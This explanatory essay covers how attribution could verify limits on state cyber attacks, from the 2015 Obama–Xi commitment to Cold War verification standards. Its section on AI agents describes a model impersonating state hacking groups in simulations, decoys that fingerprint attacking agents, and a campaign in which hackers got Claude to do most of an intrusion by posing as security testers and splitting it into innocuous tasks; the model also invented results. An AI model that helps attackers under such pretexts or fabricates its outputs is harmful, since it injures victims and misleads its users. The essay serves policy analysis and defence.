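Attribution is the main step in verifying a limit on behaviour, such as a ban on cyber attacks against power grids. Nobody can judge whether a state is keeping such a rule without working out who carried out or ordered the attacks. An inspector who counts one missile too many at a Russian base knows who has broken the treaty, but an engineer restarting a power grid after a cyber attack may not know which government did it, or whether a government was involved.

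### From a broken system to an accused government

The victim has to notice the attack, link it to a group of hackers, link the group to a state, and convince other governments.

Investigations usually begin when a computer behaves unexpectedly, but this can also happen by accident. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, gives the example of an office worker whose spreadsheet disappears. Network records show that his supervisor's computer deleted it. She may have deleted it and forgotten, someone may have tricked her into deleting it, or an intruder may have been using her account. Most of the evidence at this stage is on the victim's own machines or with internet providers, which may keep the relevant records only briefly. If an intruder disturbs nothing, the victim may have no reason to investigate.

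Investigators link an attack to a group by looking for code, servers and habits they have seen before. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, describes how this worked after the theft from Bangladesh's central bank. One string of text from the attack misspelled "already" as "alreay", and an error like that can link attacks if it appears again. The thieves' software also contained a wiping function that investigators linked to the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Security firms connected both attacks to a group they call Lazarus.

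Attackers can plant false clues. In April 2015 hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted messages from a "CyberCaliphate" on its social media pages, which led many people to blame Islamic State. By June investigators had traced the attack to a Russian group through servers, malware and timestamps.

Linking a group to a government is harder, because the files on a hacked computer rarely show who gave the order. Lin imagines an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco that comes from a woman's home computer in Arkansas. A hacker in Greece controls her machine. He is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of that group recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who complained about activity at the San Francisco facility but never mentioned hacking. Technical evidence might lead investigators to the computer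 in Greece, but whether Russia is responsible depends on what the friend meant and how much encouragement makes a government responsible.

Investigators try to fill this gap with intercepted messages, informants and judgments about who stood to gain. Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that certainty tends to fall as the questions move from how an attack worked to who wanted it and why. Motive can also mislead. After hackers disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, both the technical clues and the politics first suggested North Korea. According to E-International Relations, the FBI had intelligence that allowed it to attribute the attack to Russia.

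Attempts to convince other governments often fail because the best evidence is secret. Lin notes that when the United States blamed North Korea for the Sony attack, it reportedly relied in part on monitoring tools placed in networks before the attack. Publishing what the tools recorded could have helped North Korea find them. The FBI described similarities to earlier North Korean operations but withheld the underlying evidence to protect "sensitive sources and methods", and some outside experts doubted its conclusion.

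Rid and Buchanan think governments should publish more details than they do. These make an accusation more credible, let outsiders correct or extend the analysis, and help other potential victims defend themselves. But attackers read the reports too. When Kaspersky described a spying operation called Careto in 2014, the operators dismantled it within an hour. Publication can therefore stop a violation, but the shutdown also removes traces that might have led investigators to the next one.

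### One violation or twenty

Some invented numbers show how these steps combine. Suppose that a victim notices a violation with probability 0.6, that investigators then trace it to the right state with probability 0.5, and that the victim can prove this in public with probability 0.4. The chance of proving any one violation is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12

or 12 per cent. A government planning a single attack might accept that risk. If it commits 20 independent violations, however, the chance that its victims can prove at least one is

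1 − (1 − 0.12)²⁰ ≈ 0.92

or 92 per cent. Six violations are enough to make the odds slightly worse than even for the attacker. Attribution is thus much better at checking campaigns than single acts. It suits a rule against tampering with banks, which a cheat would probably break repeatedly, better than a rule against disabling nuclear command systems, which a cheat might break only once.

The 92 per cent figure depends heavily on the violations being independent, and they rarely are. A state that hides one attack well will probably hide the next one in the same way. If all the proof comes from a single informant, the victim may be unable to publish any of it. The table shows the effect when a step succeeds or fails for the whole campaign.

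| Steps that succeed or fail for all 20 violations together | Chance of proving at least one |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Public proof | 40% |
| Tracing and public proof | 20% |
| Noticing, tracing and public proof | 12% |

In the last case, 20 violations are no riskier for the attacker than one.

Links between attacks can also help investigators. Davis and colleagues recommend following groups of attackers for years, because they reuse code and servers, and a clue from one case may solve another. One careless operator could then expose an entire campaign.

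False accusations add up in the same way. If each of 20 attacks has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a public accusation against a particular innocent state, that state has about a 33 per cent chance of being falsely accused at least once. Lowering the standard of proof would catch more cheats, but it would also make false accusations more common, and an innocent government that expects them has less reason to stay in the agreement.

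### How attribution compares with inspection

One clear advantage of attribution over inspection is that it does not need the suspect's consent. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections force states to reveal too much. With attribution, the accuser reveals secrets instead, and it can decide case by case whether the accusation is worth revealing them.

Attribution normally begins after the harm and reveals almost nothing about what a state is preparing. Defenders sometimes find an intruder early, as with Volt Typhoon, but then they have to argue about what the intruder was planning.

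Attribution also leaves states unequally able to check compliance. New START gave the United States and Russia the same inspection rights, while attribution depends on what each state's own investigators can find. As Borghard and Lonergan note, states differ in their ability to attribute attacks, so a victim's treaty partners may be unable to check its accusation for themselves. Rid and Buchanan think that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty, and that more skilled governments are better at both uncovering other states' operations and hiding their own. A rule checked by attribution would therefore restrain weak states more than strong ones. Small countries could get evidence from allies or security companies, but they would have to take much of it on trust.

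A government can make attribution harder still by getting others to do the hacking. In 2007 a flood of traffic knocked out Estonian websites during a dispute with Russia. Estonia accused the Russian state, and Russia blamed a pro-Kremlin youth movement. *Honing Cyber Attribution* suggests assessing how likely a state is to delegate in given circumstances and using that assessment to correct errors in technical methods. This could help an analyst weigh up suspects, but it is less likely to persuade a sceptical government because it shows what a state might be inclined to do, not what it did.

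The UN's voluntary norms suggest another approach, based on what a government does once it knows about an attack. Under these norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. The 2021 UN expert report explains that a victim should notify the country an attack is coming from, and that the notified government should acknowledge the notice and take reasonable steps to stop the activity. The victim then needs to trace only the machines used in the attack, and can see for itself whether the attack stops.

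But the report also says that neither the origin of an attack nor the notification makes a state responsible for it. The report doesn't expect governments to monitor everything on their networks either, so a state that shelters hackers can claim that it looked and found nothing. Its denials become less believable if it repeats this claim after every notification, so here too, a pattern reveals more than a single incident.

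### Proposals for an international investigator

Governments might believe an accusation more readily if it came from an independent body. In 2016 Microsoft proposed one in which government and private experts would reach technical findings by consensus and submit them to peer review. CyberScoop's *Microsoft calls for UN-type body to attribute big cyberattacks* reported that the company suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a model. Microsoft's president again called for a public-private group the following year (Smith, 2017).

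Microsoft's *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online* describes an attribution body that governments would not run. Technology companies would supply most of the expertise and data. The body could consult government experts, but no government could veto its report. It would investigate only major attacks, such as those on power and water utilities, financial clearing systems or the core of the internet, and leave any punishment to states.

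RAND's plan, which Microsoft paid for, is the most detailed. Davis and colleagues propose a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of 20 to 40 experts from companies, universities and research organisations around the world. It would work as follows:

- Only a victim could request an investigation, and the consortium would choose which cases to take.
- A small team, often fewer than ten people, would examine the victim's records, and other members would try to find holes in its conclusions.
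- The parties concerned would have a chance to respond before publication.
- The consortium would publish its evidence, its level of confidence and any dissenting opinions.

Davis and colleagues exclude governments from the consortium for three reasons: they often cannot publish their evidence, they accuse others for political purposes, and they would steer the consortium away from cases that might expose their own operations. The Internet Governance Project (2017), a research group, compared this reasoning with the arguments for keeping governments out of running the internet.

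Leaving governments out also leaves the consortium without their intelligence reports, which Davis and colleagues acknowledge is a key weakness. The consortium would sometimes have to announce that it could not reach a conclusion, and this would tend to happen with the most sophisticated attacks, which a treaty would most need to attribute. It would probably do better with campaigns that leave technical traces across many victims.

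Company experts may not look neutral either. Davis and colleagues mention accusations that Kaspersky ignored suspected Russian attacks, and note that the CIA's investment fund had helped to finance Kaspersky's American competitor FireEye. They hoped that a diverse membership would solve this, and named Kaspersky, Huawei and CrowdStrike among the possible members. The United States has since banned sales of Kaspersky's software and restricted trade with Huawei, so it would be harder to bring these companies together now. A body that depends on a few large technology companies for funding might also hesitate to investigate an attack that exploited their products. *Understanding transnational attribution*, also from the Internet Governance Project, adds that non-state investigators may lack an incentive to accuse anyone publicly, or the power to impose consequences.

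International investigations have worked in other fields. After a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, a Dutch-led team published technical evidence that pointed to Russia. Russia denied responsibility, but Davis and colleagues judge that the team's openness and international membership led to general agreement that its findings were credible. An attribution body would likewise need to persuade governments with no stake in the dispute, even without a confession. That is easier with wreckage that many people have examined than with log files from one company's servers.

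No attribution body has treaty authority, most basically because no cyber arms treaty exists. RAND designed its consortium to work without one because negotiations among the major cyber powers might take years and never succeed. These powers also have reasons to refuse, since they already have strong intelligence services and would be among the most likely subjects of an investigation. Lawfare's *Microsoft Proposes an Independent Body for Making Attribution Judgments* notes that Microsoft itself expected governments to be "reluctant to empower an independent organization" to make such politically charged findings. Smith observed with some regret that when the G7, a group of large advanced economies, discussed attribution in 2017, it focused on states' ability to make their own determinations.

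Even a treaty might not be enough to establish who is responsible for an attack. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not give its inspectorate a general power to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria until 2018, more than 20 years after the treaty took effect, and Russia voted against the decision.

UN texts ask states to be careful in making accusations but create no body to judge them. The United Nations report of 2021 says that a victim should consider an incident's technical features, scale and wider context, and should consult the other states concerned. It recommends cooperation to help states "substantiate their concerns and findings before reaching a conclusion". It sets no standard of proof and does not require governments to publish their evidence. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes the factual, legal and political sides of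 attribution and suggests that states improve their technical ability to investigate. The UN's working group on cybersecurity also set up a directory of national contacts, which UNIDIR (2026) counts among the group's achievements. A victim can use the directory to find the right official to ask about an attack, but that official may work for the government responsible for it.

### What AI agents change

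Linking attacks to groups depends in large part on the habits of human hackers. When an AI agent runs the operation, it may bring habits of its own. In *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic model played five well-known hacking groups tied to Russia, China and North Korea. The researchers gave it a description of each group based on a public catalogue of hacking methods, then had it attack simulated networks guarded by AI defenders. In 20 trials, all ten attacks on an office network succeeded, and all ten on a better-separated military network failed or ended in stalemate.

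In the successful attacks, between 55 and 80 per cent of the techniques the agent used appeared in the catalogue's entry for the group it was imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that anyone with a suitable model could now pass for a state's hackers. But they also report that every trial began with the same scanning and password guessing, whichever group the agent was imitating. In eight of the ten office attacks, the agent took over the same security tool and used it to control other machines. If many attackers use similar agents, their operations may all look alike, which is a separate problem from impersonation.

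The impersonation result is the weaker of the two. Known groups share many techniques, so an attack that closely matches one entry might also match others. The researchers did not test whether the impersonation would fool human analysts. The agent also wrote no custom malware and sent no deceptive emails, although analysts rely heavily on both to recognise a group. All the main trials used the same attacking model and surrounding software, which could explain some of the similarity. The lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which supplies AI models for cybersecurity, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

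AI agents also leave new kinds of evidence. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that offer something an attacker wants, such as passwords, in return for filling in forms. One decoy asks the agent to name its model and write short explanations of its actions. Software then checks the declared name or compares the writing with samples from known models. It picked the right model out of 15 about 90 per cent of the time. In a separate test, it identified which of four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) the agent was using in 92 per cent of runs. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, their writing still contained useful clues.

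The method shows which model carried out an attack, but not who ordered it. Millions of people may use the same model, and a government could choose a rival's model to mislead investigators. Real attackers could also use models outside the list of 15. The results are more useful for linking attacks to one another, or for exposing a suspect's false account, than for identifying the state responsible.

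The company that runs the model may know much more. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the victim sees the attack while the company sees the customer's account, and neither can easily connect the two. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed odd behaviour in its test. The source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations came together.

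Chocron and colleagues propose a faster way to make the connection. An investigator plants a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, then asks AI companies to search their logs for that phrase within a short period. A match leads to the customer's account. An attacker could strip out odd phrases, so the researchers also tested signals built into information the agent needs for its task, such as the subject and layout of a web page. Removing these signals makes the agent worse at that task. The method worked reliably in their experiments and could raise the chance of tracing an attack well above the 0.5 in the example.

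AI companies' logs can help identify an attacker only if the attacker uses a model hosted by a company that is willing to search them. Chocron and colleagues cite one such case, in which a suspected Chinese state group used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 targets. But a Chinese company is unlikely to help the United States investigate a Chinese intelligence agency, and an American company might face similar pressure at home. A government can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers, leaving no outside company with logs to search. AI may therefore make criminals and careless states easier to trace, but the governments most able to run their own models are also among those whose compliance matters most.

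## Who checks in practice whether states keep their cyber promises?

No treaty body investigates cyber attacks, so most of the public evidence about them comes from private companies. A promise that the US and Chinese presidents made in 2015 shows how well this evidence works as a check. Security companies had counted Chinese break-ins for years before the promise and continued afterwards, so their figures from the two periods can be compared.

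### The Obama–Xi commitment

American officials had long accused China of hacking American companies to help their Chinese competitors. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant traced years of such thefts to a unit of the Chinese army. The US Justice Department charged five army officers in May 2014, and by September 2015 newspapers were reporting that President Obama was considering sanctions.

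When Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the two leaders announced a deal. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

This limit is narrow. Both countries could still hack each other's governments and defence contractors, and could even take a company's secrets as long as they did not mean to help a competitor. In remarks transcribed by the USC U.S.-China Institute, Obama said that the United States did not spy for commercial gain, so by his account the promise did not require it to change its behaviour.

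The deal also set up a hotline and twice-yearly talks where ministers would review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with malicious activity. But it included no way to check whether the thefts had stopped.

### An early accusation

Within a month, the American security company CrowdStrike said that hackers tied to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven of its customers, five technology companies and two drug makers (Menn 2015, *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact*). In Fortune, Addady (2015) counted 11 attempts on CrowdStrike's timeline. The first came the day after the announcement, before Xi had left the country. CrowdStrike argued that such companies were worth hacking mainly for their trade secrets.

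That argument has a serious weakness. emptywheel's *CloudStrike's Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn't Have Proof of Ongoing* (2015), a post on an American national-security blog, points out that CrowdStrike had stopped the intruders before they took anything, so there were no stolen files whose use anyone could trace. Technology companies are also ordinary intelligence targets. China hacked Google to spy on dissidents, and the United States hacked Huawei to find ways into its equipment. Drug makers may be targets too, since a leaked 2009 American list of critical infrastructure included more than 25 pharmaceutical sites. If China stole a drug formula, the proof might not appear until a Chinese company sold a copy years later, and investigators would still have to show that the formula came from the hack.

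FireEye, a competitor of CrowdStrike that had bought Mandiant, also thought it too early to call the activity economic espionage.

### FireEye's count

FireEye published much fuller data nine months after the deal, in *Redline Drawn* (2016). Its analysts reviewed activity since early 2013 by 72 groups that they believed worked from China or for Chinese state interests. They counted only successful break-ins and found 262, of which 182 were in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries.

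FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that break-ins fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. FireEye had tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, but between September 2015 and June 2016 it saw only 13 break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. According to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise.

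But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the deal. Activity dipped again shortly before Xi's visit, possibly because China wanted to avoid embarrassment. FireEye concluded that the deal was one point in a series of changes rather than a turning point.

FireEye's monthly chart probably counts a long break-in again in every month it lasted, since it shows "active" compromises and April 2014 alone accounts for more than a quarter of the 262. Part of the fall could therefore mean that defenders were removing intruders sooner. emptywheel also noted that the numbers might rise later, as companies discovered old break-ins and called FireEye in. That makes the figures for spring 2016 the least reliable, but late discoveries are unlikely to explain a decline that had started two years earlier. FireEye's report of a 90 per cent drop in Chinese hacking is more credible because the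 company sells protection against hackers, and so had little commercial reason to report a decline.

### Why did the break-ins fall?

FireEye attributed the decline in Chinese hacking to Xi's reforms, public exposure of the hacking and pressure from the American government. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, also mentioned the threat of sanctions, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. Meyers (2024), a CrowdStrike executive testifying to the US Senate, described a shift from military hackers towards contractors working for the Ministry of State Security, China's main foreign intelligence service. Some of the apparent decline may therefore have occurred because American companies had not yet learned to recognise the new hackers.

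| Explanation | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The promise | Break-ins were very low by May 2016 | The decline began more than a year before the promise |
| American pressure | The Justice Department charged the five officers just before the decline began | FireEye gives no separate trend for the United States, where the effect should have been strongest |
| Xi's reforms | His campaign against officials who misused state resources began before the decline | The main reorganisation of the army's cyber forces came only in December 2015 |
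| Public exposure | One group replaced many of its tools after a report described one of them in 2014 | The same group continued hacking |
| New or stealthier hackers | Contractors took over work from the army | It is hard to test, because nobody can count break-ins that remain hidden |

To isolate the effect of the promise, FireEye would have needed to count commercial theft separately from other spying. If the promise worked, commercial theft should have fallen while other spying continued. FireEye says it often could not tell the two apart. In one case, hackers collected files on navigation software from an American technology company, which could have helped the Chinese armed forces, a Chinese manufacturer or both. In another, three groups broke into four companies in the semiconductor business, and FireEye saw no theft.

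The data therefore support a decline in the break-ins FireEye could see, but they are little help in judging whether China kept its promise. The timing suggests that pressure mattered more than the promise, though the two are hard to separate because the threat of sanctions probably also helped produce the promise.

American officials later decided that China had broken the deal. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), said publicly that China was well outside its terms. The next month the Justice Department charged two men, alleging that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security to hack companies that run other companies' computer systems. The secretaries of state and homeland security said they were concerned that this violated the 2015 commitment. China denied the charges.

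According to the indictment, that campaign began around 2014, so it would have been under way throughout the period in which FireEye's numbers fell. An intruder who gets in through a company's IT supplier, using the supplier's passwords, is much harder to notice than one who breaks in directly. The case therefore supports the idea that some of the hacking had shifted to less visible methods.

More recent counts also do not show whether China has kept its promise. CyberScoop reported in August 2025 that CrowdStrike had seen intrusions linked to China rise by 150 per cent, but that figure covers all intrusions, including the political spying that the promise allowed. CrowdStrike (2026) found that Chinese groups targeted technology more than any other industry and described this as theft to advance China's AI industry. Such theft is closer to what the promise forbade, but CrowdStrike's evidence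 of motive is still the choice of technology companies as targets, as it was in 2015.

### Monitors without a mandate

Security companies learn about intrusions in two main ways. They install software on customers' computers that records events, such as a program starting or a connection to an unfamiliar server, and reports them to the company. They also investigate after a break-in, when the victim gives them access to its logs and hard drives. Once they know an attacker's tools and servers, they can search for traces of them at all their other customers. Weedon (2015) said in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that the security company FireEye had 3,100 customers in 67 countries.

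No government had to negotiate for this wide network, but it covers only paying customers and victims who call for help. FireEye acknowledged that its view varied by region with its customer base, though it thought the overall picture was reasonable.

Governments rely on these security companies, though nobody appointed them as monitors. CrowdStrike gave its findings to the White House before publishing them. In 2016, NDTV reported, a senior American official told reporters that FireEye's report would feed into the government's unfinished assessment of whether China was complying. Unlike arms inspectors, who have defined rights of access and must report to a treaty's members, security companies can choose what to investigate and publish, and their contracts may forbid them to name the victim. CrowdStrike declined to identify the seven companies, so outsiders could not examine the evidence.

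Competition makes up for some of this. FireEye had good reason to look for mistakes in a rival's claims, and disputed CrowdStrike's conclusion as soon as it appeared. But competing companies in the same country may share customers and blind spots.

### Which attacks get reported?

In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) looked for blind spots in 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018. Security companies had written 629 of them and independent research centres the other 71. Companies publish these reports largely to advertise their analysts' skill to potential customers. Maschmeyer and his colleagues therefore expected the companies' reports to favour attacks on wealthy victims, by well-known enemies, using impressive techniques. A researcher at one company confirmed that a report needed something new, such as a zero-day.

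The study tested this on attacks against civil society, meaning activists, journalists and charities, who can rarely afford protection. Only 82 of the 629 company reports, or 13 per cent, mentioned such attacks, and 22 made them the main subject. By itself, this is weak evidence of bias, because nobody knows what share of attacks hit civil society.

In 2016 the security company SecureWorks analysed an email campaign by APT28, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, and found that 36 per cent of the targets were in civil society. Yet of 57 company reports on APT28, only 15 mentioned such targets and two focused on them.

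The study also found that companies and independent researchers tended to blame different governments. Companies attributed 40 campaigns against civil society to a state, 35 of them to China, Russia or Iran. Independent researchers attributed six campaigns to those three countries and 11 to other governments, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Mexico, all of which have close ties to the United States.

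The numbers are small, and the independent centres have their own bias towards civil society. Deibert also directs Citizen Lab, the best known of these centres, so the study partly measures companies against his own organisation's work. The study's explanation is still plausible, and commercial incentives are enough to produce the pattern without any company hiding evidence.

This bias did little harm to the monitoring of China's 2015 promise, because American technology companies were the customers security firms most wanted to impress. It would matter more in a treaty with many members. Security firms might not monitor a poor country's networks at all, and a state that broke the rules using stolen passwords might attract less attention than one that used a zero-day.

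### Each side watches the other

FireEye's study covered only Chinese groups, so it could not show whether the United States kept its side of the promise. Chinese companies have published accusations against the United States. In 2020 Qihoo 360 said the CIA had spent 11 years hacking Chinese targets, including aviation organisations, oil companies and internet firms. It identified the hacking tools partly from CIA files that WikiLeaks had published in 2017. In 2022 Pangu Lab described a backdoor that it linked to the NSA, again partly from leaked American files.

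Leaked files are useful as evidence because anyone can compare them with the code found on a victim's machine. But they become public by accident, often years after the operation, so nobody can rely on them for routine checking. Qihoo 360's list of targets leaves the same doubt about motive as CrowdStrike's. The United States might hack an oil company to help American competitors, or to learn about China's energy supplies.

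Chinese companies are well placed to find American intruders in China, and American companies are well placed to find Chinese intruders in the United States. Together they could check whether both countries keep a promise, but neither government accepts the other side's reports. In 2024 a Chinese government computer-virus centre and Qihoo 360 claimed that the United States had invented the Volt Typhoon story. Trade restrictions widen the split, since the American ban on Kaspersky also removed its software from computers where it might have spotted intruders. Governments outside the dispute have to choose between investigators tied to one side or the other.

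### AI developers as a new kind of monitor

The developer of a hosted model can see the customer's account and receives hackers' instructions to the model as they give them. Security companies usually cannot see those instructions.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the fullest account of one such case, the campaign that Chocron and colleagues cite. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic noticed the suspicious use of Claude Code in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping the operation while it closed accounts and warned victims.

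The hackers persuaded Claude to help by pretending to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to attack or choosing which data to take. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work in between. At one technology company, it searched databases for proprietary information and sorted the results by intelligence value. It sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its output.

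Records like these could help answer the question that CrowdStrike and FireEye could not, because the hackers' instructions may reveal what they wanted and why. However, the report does not say who was to receive the proprietary information. It also does not say how Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state, so other governments would have to take that link on trust.

Two cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) show how much an AI developer can learn about misuse, and what it can't. In the first, a Russian-speaking operator stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days identifying the product's components and suppliers, including details of a product the maker had not announced. Anthropic linked the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. Given the war in Ukraine, the purpose was probably military, but a Russian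 drone manufacturer could use the same information.

In the second case, Anthropic traced a hacking operation to the Chinese city of Changsha and identified two of the participants as undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. The group collected information on foreign governments and American military websites, but its hands-on break-ins were all against targets inside China. Although Anthropic knew what the students were studying, it did not say whether they worked for the state.

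Like security companies, the companies that publish these reports have something to sell. Maschmeyer and colleagues observed that commercial reports typically describe a threat and then the product that deals with it. Anthropic's 2025 report has the same structure and ends by recommending AI, including Claude, for defence. But revealing that hackers used its model successfully also embarrasses a developer, which makes the basic facts easier to believe. Publishing evidence against American intelligence services would be a harder test for an American developer.

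### What the developers cannot see

Each AI developer can see only how its own models are used. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, but that figure excludes anything the same people did elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers rarely use only one platform and sometimes use different models for different stages of their work. A company that both makes a model and investigates break-ins can see more of what attackers do. Google has owned Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, since 2022, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers' growing use of AI for reconnaissance, deception and malware.

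Attackers can also use someone else's identity. Anthropic describes a hacker who attacked European political organisations for a month using stolen access keys, the codes that customers' software uses to connect to Claude. In such an attack, the AI developer's records point first to the customer whose key was stolen. The skill shown in an attack has also become a poor clue to who is behind it, because a single activist using AI can now run the sort of operation that once suggested a state.

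Open-weight models leave the largest gap, because their developers have no logs of what other people do with them. Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, reported in 2026 that criminals were already running customised models on their own machines, where defenders could not observe them. The company sells help with such threats, so it has an interest in stressing them, but its account fits how the technology works. Security companies would still see an attack made with such a model when it reached one of their customers.

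Developers can notice some of the attackers who use their hosted models, as long as those models are better than the open-weight models attackers can run themselves. The Chinese group of 2025 used an American model despite the risk that its developer, Anthropic, would notice. According to a 2026 Lawfare article, open-weight models could speed up an expert's work but could not yet run a whole campaign by themselves. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, finds that open models have consistently trailed the leading closed ones, so a state willing to use slightly older technology can avoid the developers altogether.

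*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that this source of evidence will shrink as attackers leave hosted models, and that the most sophisticated attackers will become especially hard to follow. A government that planned to break an agreement would have good reason to leave early. The developers would then report fewer state-run attacks, which outsiders could easily mistake for compliance.

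## How much cheating must verification be able to catch?

Some violations of a cyber or AI agreement would go unnoticed, but that was true of missile treaties too. The Congressional Research Service writes that no treaty is "100% verifiable". During the Cold War, American officials argued about how much undetected cheating the United States could tolerate.

### From adequate to effective verification

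In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on long-range missiles in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations, meaning those large enough to change the military balance, in time to respond. Negotiators also chose limits they could check. The Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that the first SALT agreement capped missile launchers rather than missiles or warheads, partly because of what the United States could monitor.

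The adequate standard allowed for the possibility that the Soviet Union would cheat. The Senate Intelligence Committee expected the Soviet Union to exploit any ambiguity in the second agreement, SALT II, and to continue most of its concealment efforts. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, argued that a cheat would face a "double bind", because any violation large enough to matter would be too large to hide. When each side had thousands of warheads, a few dozen extra would have changed little.

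The Reagan administration thought this too lenient. It believed that the Soviet Union would break treaty provisions even when doing so brought no military advantage, and that tolerating this would hurt the United States politically. Its stricter standard, "effective" verification, also required the United States to detect violations that called only for a political response. *The Verification Issue*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued that the known violations were often militarily significant. Its examples included the SS-25, a long-range missile that the Soviet Union developed in violation of SALT II.

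The best-known version of the standard comes from Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms negotiators. He said that the United States must detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit" (quoted in Ford 2009, *FMCT Verification*). James Baker, secretary of state under George H. W. Bush, added that it should detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk.

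In practice the two standards were hard to tell apart. When Nitze defended the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988, he promised "high confidence, not perfect confidence" of noticing a militarily meaningful deployment. Carter's officials could have said the same about SALT II. In *Verification*, a 1985 book for SIPRI, the physicist Allan Krass had already dismissed the change of word as mostly symbolic.

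Krass traced the argument to a disagreement about what nuclear weapons are for. People who thought they served only to deter a nuclear attack could accept sizeable shifts in numbers, as long as their own side could still retaliate. Those who thought a numerical lead helped a country get its way in a crisis wanted to catch small violations too. Krass considered military significance the only workable test, because treating every breach as equally serious will produce endless accusations. But Baker's addition is useful for cyber operations, where a cheat is likely to commit many small violations, giving investigators a better chance of proving at least one.

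### Three inspections a year or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Two years earlier the United States had asked for as many as 20 inspections. It lowered that number partly because new data showed fewer earthquakes that resembled tests.

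Three and seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Neither number came from a technical expert, as Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative*. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Half a century later, New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, according to a working paper for Deep Cuts, a German, Russian and American arms control project. Those inspectors went to declared bases, however, which is easier for a government to accept than visits to any place where there has been a tremor.

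Daley draws on a history of nuclear verification by the political scientist Nancy Gallagher. She found that technical evidence limits what governments can reasonably argue about verification but doesn't settle what is adequate. Instruments have known detection limits and false-alarm rates, and politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. Some politicians also use real uncertainties to defeat a treaty they dislike.

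In the test-ban debate, the uncertainty was over "cavity decoupling", in which a state muffles a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground chamber. This does weaken the seismic signal, but a cheating state would also need suitable rock, and would have to dig the chamber unnoticed and keep radioactive gases from escaping. Opponents of a ban assumed the state would manage all of this, while supporters stressed how much could go wrong, and the two sides could not settle how much risk to accept on scientific grounds alone.

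SALT's reputation also changed with the president. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported good Soviet compliance, but the Reagan administration rejected the agreements. Krass says it did so on the same evidence, which is slightly overstated because American intelligence did not find the Krasnoyarsk radar or detect an SS-25 flight test until 1983.

Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, looked for a similar pattern across 31 arms control agreements. They scored each from 0 to 100 on features such as how much inspectors could see and whether inspections were automatic. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged only 14 points more than those on low-risk ones. START scored 59 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19, although biological weapons could kill huge numbers of people. Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions mainly to the politics of each negotiation. They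 did the work at a two-day research event and chose the weights themselves. They also scored what the treaties provide for, which may differ from what inspectors could find. Even so, a small change in the weights would not close the gap between those two treaties.

Research can sometimes narrow such disputes. For example, American and Soviet scientists ran joint experiments on monitoring nuclear tests, which led both governments to revise their views of what the instruments could do (Egel and Vaynman, *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, 2021).

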